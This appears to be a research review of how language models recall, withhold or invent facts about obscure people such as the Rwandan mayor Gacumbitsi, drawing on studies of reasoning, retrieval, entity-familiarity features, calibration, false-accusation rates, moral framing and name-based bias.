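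Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps models answer questions that need no deduction. The first is that it gives the model extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The second is that recalling related facts leads the model to the missing one. For example, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order.

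Recalling related facts can also lead the model to a wrong answer if those facts are false. On the same questions, it answered correctly 41.4% of the time when every fact in its reasoning was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions cause mistakes in both the recalled facts and the answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared repeated attempts at the same question, and attempts containing a false fact were still less accurate, though by a smaller margin. A model that first placed Gacumbitsi in the wrong commune might then attribute another mayor's crimes to him.

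*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models' default reasoning is not the best kind for recalling stored facts, and that further training can improve it.

These experiments used specific questions with short answers, but people often just ask a chatbot to tell them about someone. For such requests, Giordano and Razniewski found that more reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but did affect Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At high effort, Opus left 15 of 500 subjects blank, compared with 90 at low effort, and its coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. However, its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%, so part of what it added had no support in the documents.

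### How far retrieval closes the gap

Search helps a model most with subjects it has stored few facts about. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested whether models could identify the person or thing that a text and picture referred to. For a fairly small reasoning model, adding Wikipedia searches improved results by 3.8% overall and by 18.8% for subjects with sparse Wikidata entries. Reasoning without search had no significant effect on results for rare subjects. This is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' results, since reasoning mostly recovers stored facts and a small model has stored few about rare subjects. Failed searches accounted for 72% of the remaining errors.

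Accuracy can still be much lower for less popular subjects when a system uses retrieval. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), a system that looks up information to answer questions about pictures got 74.3% right when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% when it had fewer than 100. In a manual review of 1,200 failures, 26% happened because the subject was missing from the collection being searched. In another 12% the search missed a subject that was in the collection, and in 8% the system found the right text but still answered wrongly. A chatbot that searches the whole web would run into missing subjects less often, and a typed name is easier to look up than a face in a photograph.

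Neural search can miss rare names because of how it compares texts. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that this conversion keeps the general sense but can blur exact names. A question about one Rwandan mayor might therefore return a page about another. Keyword search instead looks for the same words in the question and the document. In the tests described in *RPDR* (2026), keyword search beat standard neural search on questions about long-tail (little-known) subjects and lost to it on questions about more common ones. After training on suitable extra examples, neural search beat keyword search on long-tail subjects too.

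Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how often neural search finds a given subject. They mixed the subject's page with hundreds of unrelated ones, 800 in most tests, and searched with a description of something connected to the subject, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church. Contriever, a widely used system, placed the page in the first 50 results about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% for picking pages at random. Other systems did considerably better, but all of them consistently missed some subjects.

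Taghavi and colleagues' result is easy to overstate because they did not sort subjects by fame, and they rely on earlier research for the claim that search does worse on little-known subjects. Their searches also left out the subject's name, so the result applies more directly to a user who asks which local officials organised killings in eastern Rwanda than to one who asks about Gacumbitsi by name. Adding explanatory text from Wikipedia to documents that mentioned hard-to-find subjects improved search results on average, but this would do little to help find a perpetrator who has no Wikipedia article.

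### Which facts about a perpetrator probably go first

No published test shows the order in which models lose facts about less-known perpetrators, so what follows is inference. Recall should depend mostly on how often texts state a fact together with the person's name and how easily a model could guess it. Li measures the difficulty of guessing in bits, where each bit is one choice between two equally likely options. Picking one year out of about 500 takes roughly 9 bits. By the same reasoning, an exact date of birth within a fifty-year span takes about 14 bits, and a verdict of guilty or acquitted takes at most one.

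Dates are therefore likely to be among the first facts that models get wrong as a person gets less known. Giordano and Razniewski found that dates of birth and death were among the facts models most often got wrong, though this is partly because models state them so often. The training text may also be inconsistent. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) cites two websites that give birth dates for Mother Teresa one day apart. For an obscure person, there would be few other pages with the correct date to outweigh such an error.

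The length of a prison sentence is almost as hard to guess as a date, particularly after an appeal has changed it. Recall of details about victims should also decline early. The two tenants killed after Gacumbitsi evicted them appear in little besides court documents, and a model that can't reliably recall how many people died at Nyarubuye might give the death toll for the whole genocide instead.

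Recall of rank or office should last longer, because writers tend to repeat it next to the name. A model would probably still recall "mayor of Rusumo" in some form, perhaps as "a local official". Models may also confuse obscure people with better-known ones. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* shows that models often choose a famous wrong answer over an obscure right one in multiple-choice tests. A model asked who ordered a massacre in a small commune might wrongly name Bagosora.

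The verdict is probably what a model retains longest, or appears to, since the model can often guess it. A model that has kept only the link between Gacumbitsi's name and the Rwandan genocide can correctly guess that a court convicted him, but the same guess would be wrong for anyone the tribunal acquitted. Li gives an example of general knowledge outlasting, or at least preceding, the details. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could say that a Chinese student hacking contest existed, but it made up the names of the challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

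If this order is right, a model will often recall enough about an obscure perpetrator to condemn him in general terms, but not what he did. For example, it could call Gacumbitsi a convicted génocidaire but omit that he killed a man himself at the church and gave the signal for the massacre to begin.

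## Unknown names: declining to answer, guessing and false accusation

When a model has stored almost nothing about a person, its only reliable response is to abstain, which here means stating that it has no reliable information. It can instead describe someone else with the same name, invent a harmless biography, or invent a crime.

The harm from the other answers depends on who the person is. If a user asks about a militia leader who has killed people and the model describes a village schoolteacher, the answer makes the militia leader look innocent. If the user asks about a real schoolteacher with the same name and the model accurately describes the militia leader, the schoolteacher is falsely accused.

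A model can decline to answer only part of a question. It might have stored that Gacumbitsi was a mayor convicted of genocide, but not his sentence. It should then give the conviction and decline to give the sentence. To do that, it needs some internal sign of what it has stored, and its training must teach it to use that sign when deciding whether to decline.

### How a model recognises a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break the activity inside a model into separate patterns called features, each of which tends to become active for one kind of input. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were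 active almost only for known subjects of all four kinds, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a feature for known subjects, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated one for unknown subjects.

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma 2 model declined nearly every question. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent basketball player. The unknown-entity feature also weakened the parts of the model that normally fetch facts about a subject. The autoencoders came from the version of Gemma 2 that had only been pretrained, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training had apparently adapted an existing recognition mechanism to control refusals.

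In a March 2025 study published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic described more of the mechanism behind guessing and declining to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model guessed "Pickleball", although the name was unfamiliar. When asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and declined to answer. Anthropic found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. Batkin's name did not have this effect, but when the researchers activated the "known answer" features artificially, the model named a seemingly random sport for him.

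### When a name is only half familiar

This mechanism can fail because it responds to the name, even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. In the Transformer Circuits Thread study, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-entity features, and when the researchers suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to answer about him too.

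The researchers caution that they identified only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features far more strongly than they normally vary, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan.

As with Karpathy, a model that has stored only a link between an obscure perpetrator's name and the Rwandan genocide might guess at the person's role instead of declining to answer. But text about a massacre names witnesses, survivors, investigators and defence lawyers as well as killers. A witness named in the same court papers as Gacumbitsi could be equally familiar to the model, which could then wrongly say that the witness was convicted. This is an inference from the mechanism, and researchers have not tested it on such names.

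An experiment in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) supports the part about familiarity. Brzezinka asked Google's Gemma-4-12B about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. The model declined to answer for 24% of the famous athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. Brzezinka then strengthened a single pattern of activity in the model that distinguished the famous names from the others. Refusals for the obscure and invented athletes fell from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. Weakening the same pattern made it decline to answer for every famous athlete. Random changes of the same size produced garbled text and no refusals, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the results. The experiment covered one model and one profession.

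### Models that hardly ever decline

A model can distinguish famous names from invented ones internally and still almost never decline to answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), four small Polish models answered questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes. A measure of their internal activity, taken before they began to answer, ranked a famous name above an invented one in at least 94% of pairs. Yet their 2,520 answers contained only two refusals and one hedge, although about 1,680 concerned obscure or invented athletes.

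The models also made mistakes about famous people. Under strict marking, the largest of the four models got all five answers right for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. The small models mostly failed by identifying the athlete correctly but inventing achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A similar answer about a perpetrator would name the right man and the right war but add a massacre he had no part in.

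The graded study also compared the largest models of four families on a wider set of Polish names. In all four, an internal measure ranked real names above invented ones in 86% to 93% of pairs. Spelling may explain some of this, since a simple program using only the letters reached 79%. Three of the models never declined in 1,600 answers each. Gemma-4-12B declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies on top of the familiarity signal. This pattern resembles the many empty lists that GPT-5.4 returned for people in Giordano and Razniewski's test.

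Gemma's error rate depended heavily on how the test scored abstention. It was 60% when the marking mostly counted refusals as correct, which measures how often the model misled the user. Among only the names it answered about, the rate was about 90%, which measures how far a user could trust its answers.

Asking a model whether it knows a name may help to catch invented names, but it is a poor guide to what that model has stored about an obscure person. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested a version of this by having models choose which of two names they recognised better. A model's choices correlated at about 0.6 with how widely other models recognised the names, but hardly at all with its own record of giving correct facts about them. The models almost never chose an invented name over one they knew.

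In their main test, Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, and told them to answer "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. They gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that the question had not supplied, so a biography of a namesake scored zero. Only about one model in eight recognised a typical gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The score does not show how many of the others answered "unknown", because that answer and an invented biography both score zero. Some models never answered "unknown" and confidently invented facts instead.

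### Why a confident tone proves little

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A well-calibrated model would be easy to make safe, because software could withhold any answer below a chosen confidence level. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, undermines this by making models more confident in wrong answers.

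They compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, on 22,267 factual questions. They defined the confidence of an answer as

$$\bar{p} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_1$ to $p_T$ are the probabilities the model gave them. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, its confidence is 0.96. Huang and colleagues counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, give the share of all such confident answers that were wrong.

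| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share wrong before | Share wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Confident correct answers also increased, but by much less, so high confidence became a weaker sign that an answer was correct. The errors were concentrated on subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly Wikipedia page views, a range that would include many moderately documented perpetrators.

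The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper's results conflict. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose 35-fold after post-training in one comparison but only tenfold, from 92 to 924, in another. Accuracy fell after post-training in the main results but rose in a breakdown by question set. Still, every comparison of these models shows a large increase in confident errors. The chat format accounts for part of the increase, but without it the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals.

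Huang and colleagues put much of the blame on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the common method they analyse, the penalty for each pair is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ measures how far training has raised the better answer relative to the worse one. The penalty is 0.69 when $m$ is 0, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. It never reaches zero, so training always favours a wider gap, even when the model has no stored fact to justify one. In one family of models whose intermediate versions are public, confident errors rose from 63 after pretraining to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after preference training and 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

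Capping the gap reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by 35% compared with the standard method after eight passes through the training data, but by only 2.4% after one pass. The cap might therefore make little difference to a short training run.

Whether later training teaches models to decline, as it did in the work on Claude and Gemma, depends on what the training rewards. The tests also differed. Huang and colleagues told the models to answer "with only the entity name", which discourages "I don't know". When they instead asked the models to say "I don't know" if in doubt, Qwen3-8B's confident errors fell by about three quarters, but it also lost about a third of its confident correct answers. The same instruction removed only 8% of Mistral-7B's confident errors. None of this shows how confident the much larger models behind current commercial chatbots are when they are wrong.

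For each confidently wrong answer, Huang and colleagues also ranked all possible first tokens by probability and looked for one that would begin the correct answer. That token's median rank was 6 in Mistral-7B and 5 in Qwen3-8B for questions about common facts, but 42 and 16 for rare facts. It fell outside the first hundred for 35% of Mistral-7B's confident errors on rare facts, compared with 8% on common ones. The rare and common facts came from two different question sets, one generated from Wikidata and the other written by quiz enthusiasts, so fame may not explain the whole difference.

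When a model gives a false answer about an obscure person, asking again often doesn't produce the true one. Mistral-7B repeated about 68% of its confident errors when Huang and colleagues sampled its answers again with some randomness. A chatbot could therefore give the same false account of a militia leader five times, so agreement between its answers doesn't show that the account is true.

### Accusing the innocent

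A small study, *Good/Evil Reputation Judgment of Celebrities by LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Tsuchida, Yokoyama and Utsuro, 2025), offers some evidence on how often a model condemns people who have done nothing wrong. The researchers collected web pages about ten Japanese entertainers and had GPT-4o sort 71 aspects of their lives, such as "musical activities" or "drug incident", into four categories. The table compares GPT-4o's judgements with the researchers' own labels.

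| Researchers' label | GPT-4o: illegal | GPT-4o: legal but unethical | GPT-4o: only unpopular | GPT-4o: not particularly evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal but unethical | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only unpopular | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not particularly evil | 0 | 1 | 0 | 64 |

GPT-4o matched the labels in 69 of 71 cases (97%), only four more than a program that always chose "not particularly evil" would have matched (65, or 92%). It was too harsh in both of its mistakes. One of them, treating an entertainer's comeback as unethical, was the only wrongful condemnation among the 65 harmless items. With so few items, the true rate of wrongful condemnation could be close to zero or as high as 8%.

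In a second test, the model judged 22 celebrities as whole people. It matched the researchers' label for 14 of them from its training alone and for 21 when it also received information from web pages. Without the web pages, it judged eight celebrities "not particularly evil" when the researchers disagreed. The scandals involving these eight came to light after the model's training data ended in October 2023.

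When the model lacked the relevant facts, it cleared people instead of accusing them. The instructions offered no option for "I don't know", so clearing them was the mildest answer available. An obscure war criminal might be wrongly cleared in the same way. But the celebrities had long careers that the model had presumably learned to treat as harmless, and it would have no such background on an unknown name. The researchers also assigned the labels themselves, and the labels concerned scandals, not atrocities.

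Retrieval helped less when it drew on few pages. Tsuchida and colleagues gave a similar task to Microsoft Copilot, which did its own searches and used only two or three pages per person, while their own method used twenty. For the five entertainers with scandals, Copilot judged about 71% of the topics correctly. Some errors were too harsh and others too lenient. It treated one person's unusual fashion as a reason for criticism, and another's arrest record as mere unpopularity. The comparison is rough because Copilot also chose its own topics, but two or three pages may be all that a search finds about an obscure person.

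The wording of a question could also introduce a false accusation. When Li and Shi mentioned a person's best-known work in the question, models repeated it but gave no more independent facts about the person than when the question left it out. Similarly, if a user asks about "the man who ordered the killings", a model with no stored information about him may repeat the accusation.

Even a low rate of false accusation matters, because most people are not perpetrators. Suppose users ask a model about 1,000 obscure people, 10 of whom are perpetrators. The model correctly describes the crimes of 6 perpetrators, but it also wrongly accuses 1% of the other 990 people, which is about 10. About 10 of its 16 accusations are therefore false.

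In general, if $b$ is the share of perpetrators among the names, $s$ the share of perpetrators whom the model correctly accuses, and $f$ the share of innocent people whom it wrongly accuses, the share of accusations that are false is

$$\frac{f(1-b)}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

With the numbers above, 62% of the model's accusations would be false. For that share to fall to 10%, the model could wrongly accuse only about one in 1,500 innocent people. The share also depends heavily on whom users ask about. If half of the 1,000 people were perpetrators, the same model would make 300 correct accusations and 5 false ones.

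A second model that is more willing to condemn correctly accuses 9 of the 10 perpetrators, but it also accuses 3% of the innocent people, or about 30. More than three quarters of its accusations are therefore false. On a test made up only of perpetrators, it would still score 90%, against 60% for the first model, and would look like the better judge of obscure wrongdoers. To measure reliability, a test must also count how often a model accuses people who did nothing.

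## Moral judgement, moral framing and caveats

Anyone who counts how often a model condemns people must first decide what counts as condemnation. One answer about a perpetrator may contain no word like "evil" and still leave no doubt that he committed a grave crime. Another may deplore violence at length without making clear who was responsible for it. Consider three invented answers to a question about Sylvestre Gacumbitsi. The first consists entirely of facts:

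Sylvestre Gacumbitsi was the mayor of Rusumo in Rwanda. In April 1994 he urged people to kill their Tutsi neighbours, killed a man at the church in Nyarubuye and gave the signal for a massacre there. An international tribunal convicted him of genocide, and he died in 2023 while serving a life sentence.

The second uses softer words:

> Sylvestre Gacumbitsi was a long-serving mayor of Rusumo with a good reputation in his commune. During the unrest of April 1994, many people lost their lives at Nyarubuye. An international court later found that he bore some responsibility for the events.

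The third is neutral about the man but ends with a lesson:

> Sylvestre Gacumbitsi was the mayor of Rusumo from 1983 to 1994. In April 1994 a massacre took place at a church in Nyarubuye, and he later stood trial before an international tribunal. His story is a sobering reminder of where hatred can lead.

An answer's moral judgement is its stated or implied evaluation of a person or deed. The first answer's judgement of Gacumbitsi is sound because the reader learns that he incited, started and took part in the killing of people for their ethnicity, and the answer doesn't need to add that this was wrong.

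Moral framing is how an answer conveys judgement through its choice of words, emphasis and omissions. Each statement in the second answer is defensible on its own, but together they would probably lead a reader to conclude that a decent official had failed to keep order. "Unrest" and "lost their lives" leave out the killers, "some responsibility" understates a conviction for genocide, and the official's good reputation comes first.

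A caveat is an added sentence that condemns, warns or draws a lesson, and that an editor could delete without changing the facts given. The third answer ends with a caveat but leaves out what Gacumbitsi did and whether the tribunal convicted him, and it contains no sound judgement of him. The all-facts answer does contain a sound judgement, without a caveat. A program that counted moralising sentences would wrongly rank the third answer above the all-facts answer.

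A model could easily give the third answer about somebody it knows almost nothing about. In Giordano and Razniewski's test, GPT-5.4 covered far more of the facts about events than of the facts about people. A model like that might condemn the massacre at Nyarubuye and draw a lesson from it but leave out the mayor's part, and so judge the deed soundly without judging the person.

### What developers ask for

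OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to take no side on most moral questions. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, for example, a model should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives. Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception. If a user asks whether genocide is justified, the model should clearly say it is wrong. Where there is no moral ambiguity, it should avoid "false neutrality" and excessive qualifications.

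Other passages encourage restraint. Models should avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics where an objective stance is appropriate, unless they are quoting someone or citing a specific source. One passage rules out "blanket condemnation", but it is unclear whether this covers atrocities or only theories and practices that lack factual support. In one example, OpenAI marks an answer about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder as a violation, partly because its tone is too moralistic.

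These passages deal with moral questions and debates, whereas a user who asks about a perpetrator usually wants to know who he was. Two of the document's examples are closer to that case. In one, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer begins with his regime's responsibility for millions of deaths through forced collectivisation, purges and the gulag, then gives the argument. Refusing to write the argument counts as a violation. In the other, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989. A rejected answer describes the square's monuments and national celebrations but omits the massacre, much as an answer about Gacumbitsi might dwell on his years as a good mayor.

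The all-facts answer about Gacumbitsi appears to meet these standards. It describes the killings plainly and attributes the strongest word, "genocide", to the court. The rule about subjective terms is harder to apply to a militia leader whom no court has tried. A model can cite many historians who call Hitler a mass murderer, but it may have only one human rights report on the militia leader. A model that followed the rule faithfully might therefore describe him in milder words, even if it could state exactly what he had done. This is an inference from the document's wording, and nobody has shown that models behave this way.

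The document describes a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect it. Other companies that build on the models can change many of the defaults, including the objective point of view. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) include clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which could matter when a user asks why an acquitted man committed genocide. The notes mention no change to the rules on genocide or neutrality, but they refer to some small edits without describing them.

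Anthropic relies more on general judgement than on specific rules. Askell and colleagues worry about models that recommend professional help by rote. The same worry would apply equally to a model trained to end every account of an atrocity with a lesson, whether or not the reader needed one. Their document doesn't fully fit every model Anthropic builds, since some have specialised uses.

### The dispute over caveats

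Some historians think the lessons do harm. In a chapter of Lee and colleagues' collection, Todd Presner and members of his laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, argue that language models produce "history as vibe", text that sounds coherent and authoritative but has no real grounding in knowledge. They say it typically contains overused metaphors such as "humanity's darkest chapter", tidy moral lessons, and an optimism that turns atrocities into stories of resilience and hope. They also found that models leave out or play down critical information and tend to avoid politically charged words.

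Presner and his colleagues trace these habits to the way models work. A model predicts what is statistically likely, so its account drifts towards the average of what people have written and leaves out contradictions and less common voices. They compare the result to generic stock footage in a film. "Humanity's darkest chapter" would fit the Holocaust, Rwanda or Cambodia equally well, so readers learn nothing about any of them from the phrase, though they may still feel they have understood something.

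Their worst case is a model that lacks suitable sources and makes up names, events and explanations in the same solemn tone. A model that knows nothing about Gacumbitsi can still call the killings at Nyarubuye a dark chapter, though it would need to know a good deal to describe what he did there. If readers take a solemn tone as a sign of knowledge, it will mislead them most about obscure perpetrators, for whom the model has the fewest facts.

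The chapter gives no count of how often these features occur, and it is about the Holocaust, not individual perpetrators. Presner and his colleagues accept that models often describe well-documented events accurately. Their explanation may also be incomplete. Tidy lessons could come from averaging over pretraining text, but they could equally come from later training in which people or other models rated answers higher when they ended with a moral. In that case, a developer could remove the lessons fairly easily without improving the history.

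The opposing argument is that not mentioning a perpetrator's guilt can make them seem normal. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models treat political leaders, warns that models could unintentionally legitimise authoritarian figures, especially in education. A biography that listed only a commander's promotions and the roads he built could do the same.

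This danger is greater for obscure people. Nearly every reader will know what Hitler did even if an answer describes him only as the German chancellor from 1933 to 1945, but hardly any will know what Gacumbitsi did if it describes him only as the mayor of Rusumo from 1983 to 1994. Treating the two men equally may therefore require a more explicit answer about Gacumbitsi.

The two sides share some concerns. Critics of stock phrases also object to sanitised language and omissions, and people who worry about normalisation need the answer to make guilt clear, which a verdict does better than a lesson. Both should be satisfied with the all-facts answer about Gacumbitsi.

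They could still disagree about narrow questions. Suppose a user asks only when Gacumbitsi became mayor. The answer is 1983, and a historian checking dates would not want a paragraph on genocide. But OpenAI also tells its models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and his conviction would do that for most people. A clause mentioning it would take the historian a second or two to read, and everyone else would learn the most important fact about him.

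### Rating the attitude of a description

Moral judgements are harder to score than dates. Buyl and colleagues, whose popularity index was described earlier, first asked a model to tell them about a person, without mentioning morality. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of that person, on a five-option scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, described the American intelligence leaker Edward Snowden and then rated its own description as neutral.

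They did this for 3,991 political figures with 19 models, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). They also tagged each person with positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

Models rated the same people differently depending on the language. Ratings in English, French and Spanish were similar to one another, and relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Ratings in Arabic were relatively favourable to advocates of free markets, and those in Russian reflected a more critical view of the West. A model might therefore judge the same militia leader differently in two languages, even if it had the same facts in both.

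The developer's region also mattered. Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The people the Chinese models rated much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's model was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's to people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority.

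These differences are relative, so a Soviet leader could score higher in Chinese than in English and still get a negative rating in both. Buyl and colleagues also decline to call any model biased, because they doubt there is a neutral position to measure bias from. That stance is reasonable on tax policy or nationalism, but less helpful for judging descriptions of a convicted génocidaire, some of which are plainly wrong.

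One drawback of the method for studying obscure perpetrators is that a rating of "neutral" has several possible causes. The model may have lacked the facts, chosen soft words for them, or described terrible acts in a dry tone, as a court does. Anyone comparing ratings by the perpetrators' fame would need to distinguish these causes.

Buyl and colleagues checked each description against the person's Wikipedia summary and filtered out poor ones, to make sure the model had described the right person. Their results therefore show how models describe people they have some information about. Such a study would exclude answers that confuse an obscure commander with someone else, which are among the answers users most need to worry about.

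### Direct questions and indirect ones

A model's judgement of a leader may also depend on whether the user asks for one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested eight models in English and Mandarin. In one test, they asked 39 questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy. The model answered on a four-point scale. They converted each answer $x$ to a score

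$$s = \frac{x - 2.5}{1.5}$$

which runs from −1 for the least favourable answer to 1 for the most favourable, and averaged the scores for each leader.

In English, all eight models rated authoritarian leaders lower on average than democratic ones. The gap was between 0.14 and 0.24, or only about a fifth to a third of a point on the original four-point scale. In Mandarin, the gap was smaller for six of the eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta often refused to answer, so their averages are less informative.

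In another test, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked each model, without mentioning politics, to name a role model for each of 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the names were political figures, and 35.9% of those figures were authoritarian, or about 14% of all the names. In Mandarin, authoritarian figures made up about 19% of all the names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named Fidel Castro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named Bashar al-Assad, the former president of Syria, whose government bombed and tortured its own citizens.

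The models seem to have read "role model" as something like "important person". When the researchers defined the term explicitly in follow-up tests on three models, authoritarian figures came up less often but did not disappear. In countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the political figures the models named were authoritarian. Fame probably explains part of this, since a long-serving ruler may be one of the few names a model can readily recall from a country that people seldom write about in English.

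One test covered leaders in office and the other included many who had left office or died, so the results do not show models contradicting themselves about the same people. Not every authoritarian leader has committed atrocities. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the eight models tested, also classified all the names as democratic or authoritarian, and some are hard to place in either group. Still, a model can disapprove of authoritarian leaders when asked about them and recommend some of them when asked about something else. Asking only "Was this man a criminal?" would miss that kind of failure.

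### When only the name changes

The argument's second premise is that a model's judgement of a person depends on what it recalls about them. One way to test this is to give the model all the facts it needs and change only the name. If its judgement changes, the cause must be something it associates with the name.

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested whether models label a sentence differently when only the name in it changes. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of several tasks, with a gap for the name. One sentence reads "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties." The right label is "conflict of interest", whoever X is. They filled the gaps with the names of 984 politicians, and did the same with countries and 1,200 companies in sentences written for them. Sixteen models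 then labelled the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, which produced about 1.9 billion data points.

The score for a name $e$ in a sentence $t$ starts from the probabilities that the model gives to each possible label $l$:

$$s(e,t) = \sum_{l} w_l \, P(l \mid t, e)$$

The weight $w_l$ is positive for a desirable label, such as "credible", and negative for an undesirable one. Elbouanani and colleagues then compare the result with those for all the other names in the same sentence:

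$$\delta(e,t) = \frac{s(e,t) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average over all names and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the names differ. The name's score for a task is the average of $\delta$ over all the sentences in that task.

In an invented example with four politicians, a sentence describes clear misconduct. The label "misconduct" has a weight of −1, and "no misconduct" has a weight of 1.

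| Politician | Probability of "misconduct" | Raw score $s$ | Normalised score $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | −0.90 | +1.41 |
| B | 97% | −0.94 | 0 |
| C | 97% | −0.94 | 0 |
| D | 99% | −0.98 | −1.41 |

The average raw score is −0.94 and the standard deviation is about 0.028, so a difference of 0.04 becomes a normalised score of 1.41. These scores need careful reading because the model gives the right label a probability close to 1 for all four politicians, and the large normalised scores come from differences of two percentage points. The normalised scores also would not show if a model was too lenient towards everybody, because their average for each sentence is always zero.

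The names made a consistent difference in the real tests. Donald Trump had the lowest score of any politician (−0.87), and Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, had the highest (+0.55). Politicians of the centre and left averaged +0.040, and those of the right and far right averaged −0.052. Among countries, North Korea scored −1.26 and Sweden +0.62.

The effect of a name also depended on the task. Israel had an average score of 0.149 on three tasks, but −0.427 when the models judged whether a sentence described a breach of international law. A perpetrator's name might similarly affect how models judge a sentence about a massacre much more than how they judge one about his leadership.

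Elbouanani and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The average size of the bias, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell by about a fifth, from 0.432 to 0.346, but names that had pulled the labels up or down before tuning still did so afterwards. They conclude that this training restrains how models express their associations without changing the associations. Larger models showed more bias than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076).

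The drop after instruction tuning deserves some caution. The reported effect size, which compares the change with the spread of the scores, is 0.086, and researchers usually call anything below about 0.2 negligible. The paper also gives the same two numbers, 0.432 and 0.346, for the variation between languages, so one pair may be a copying mistake.

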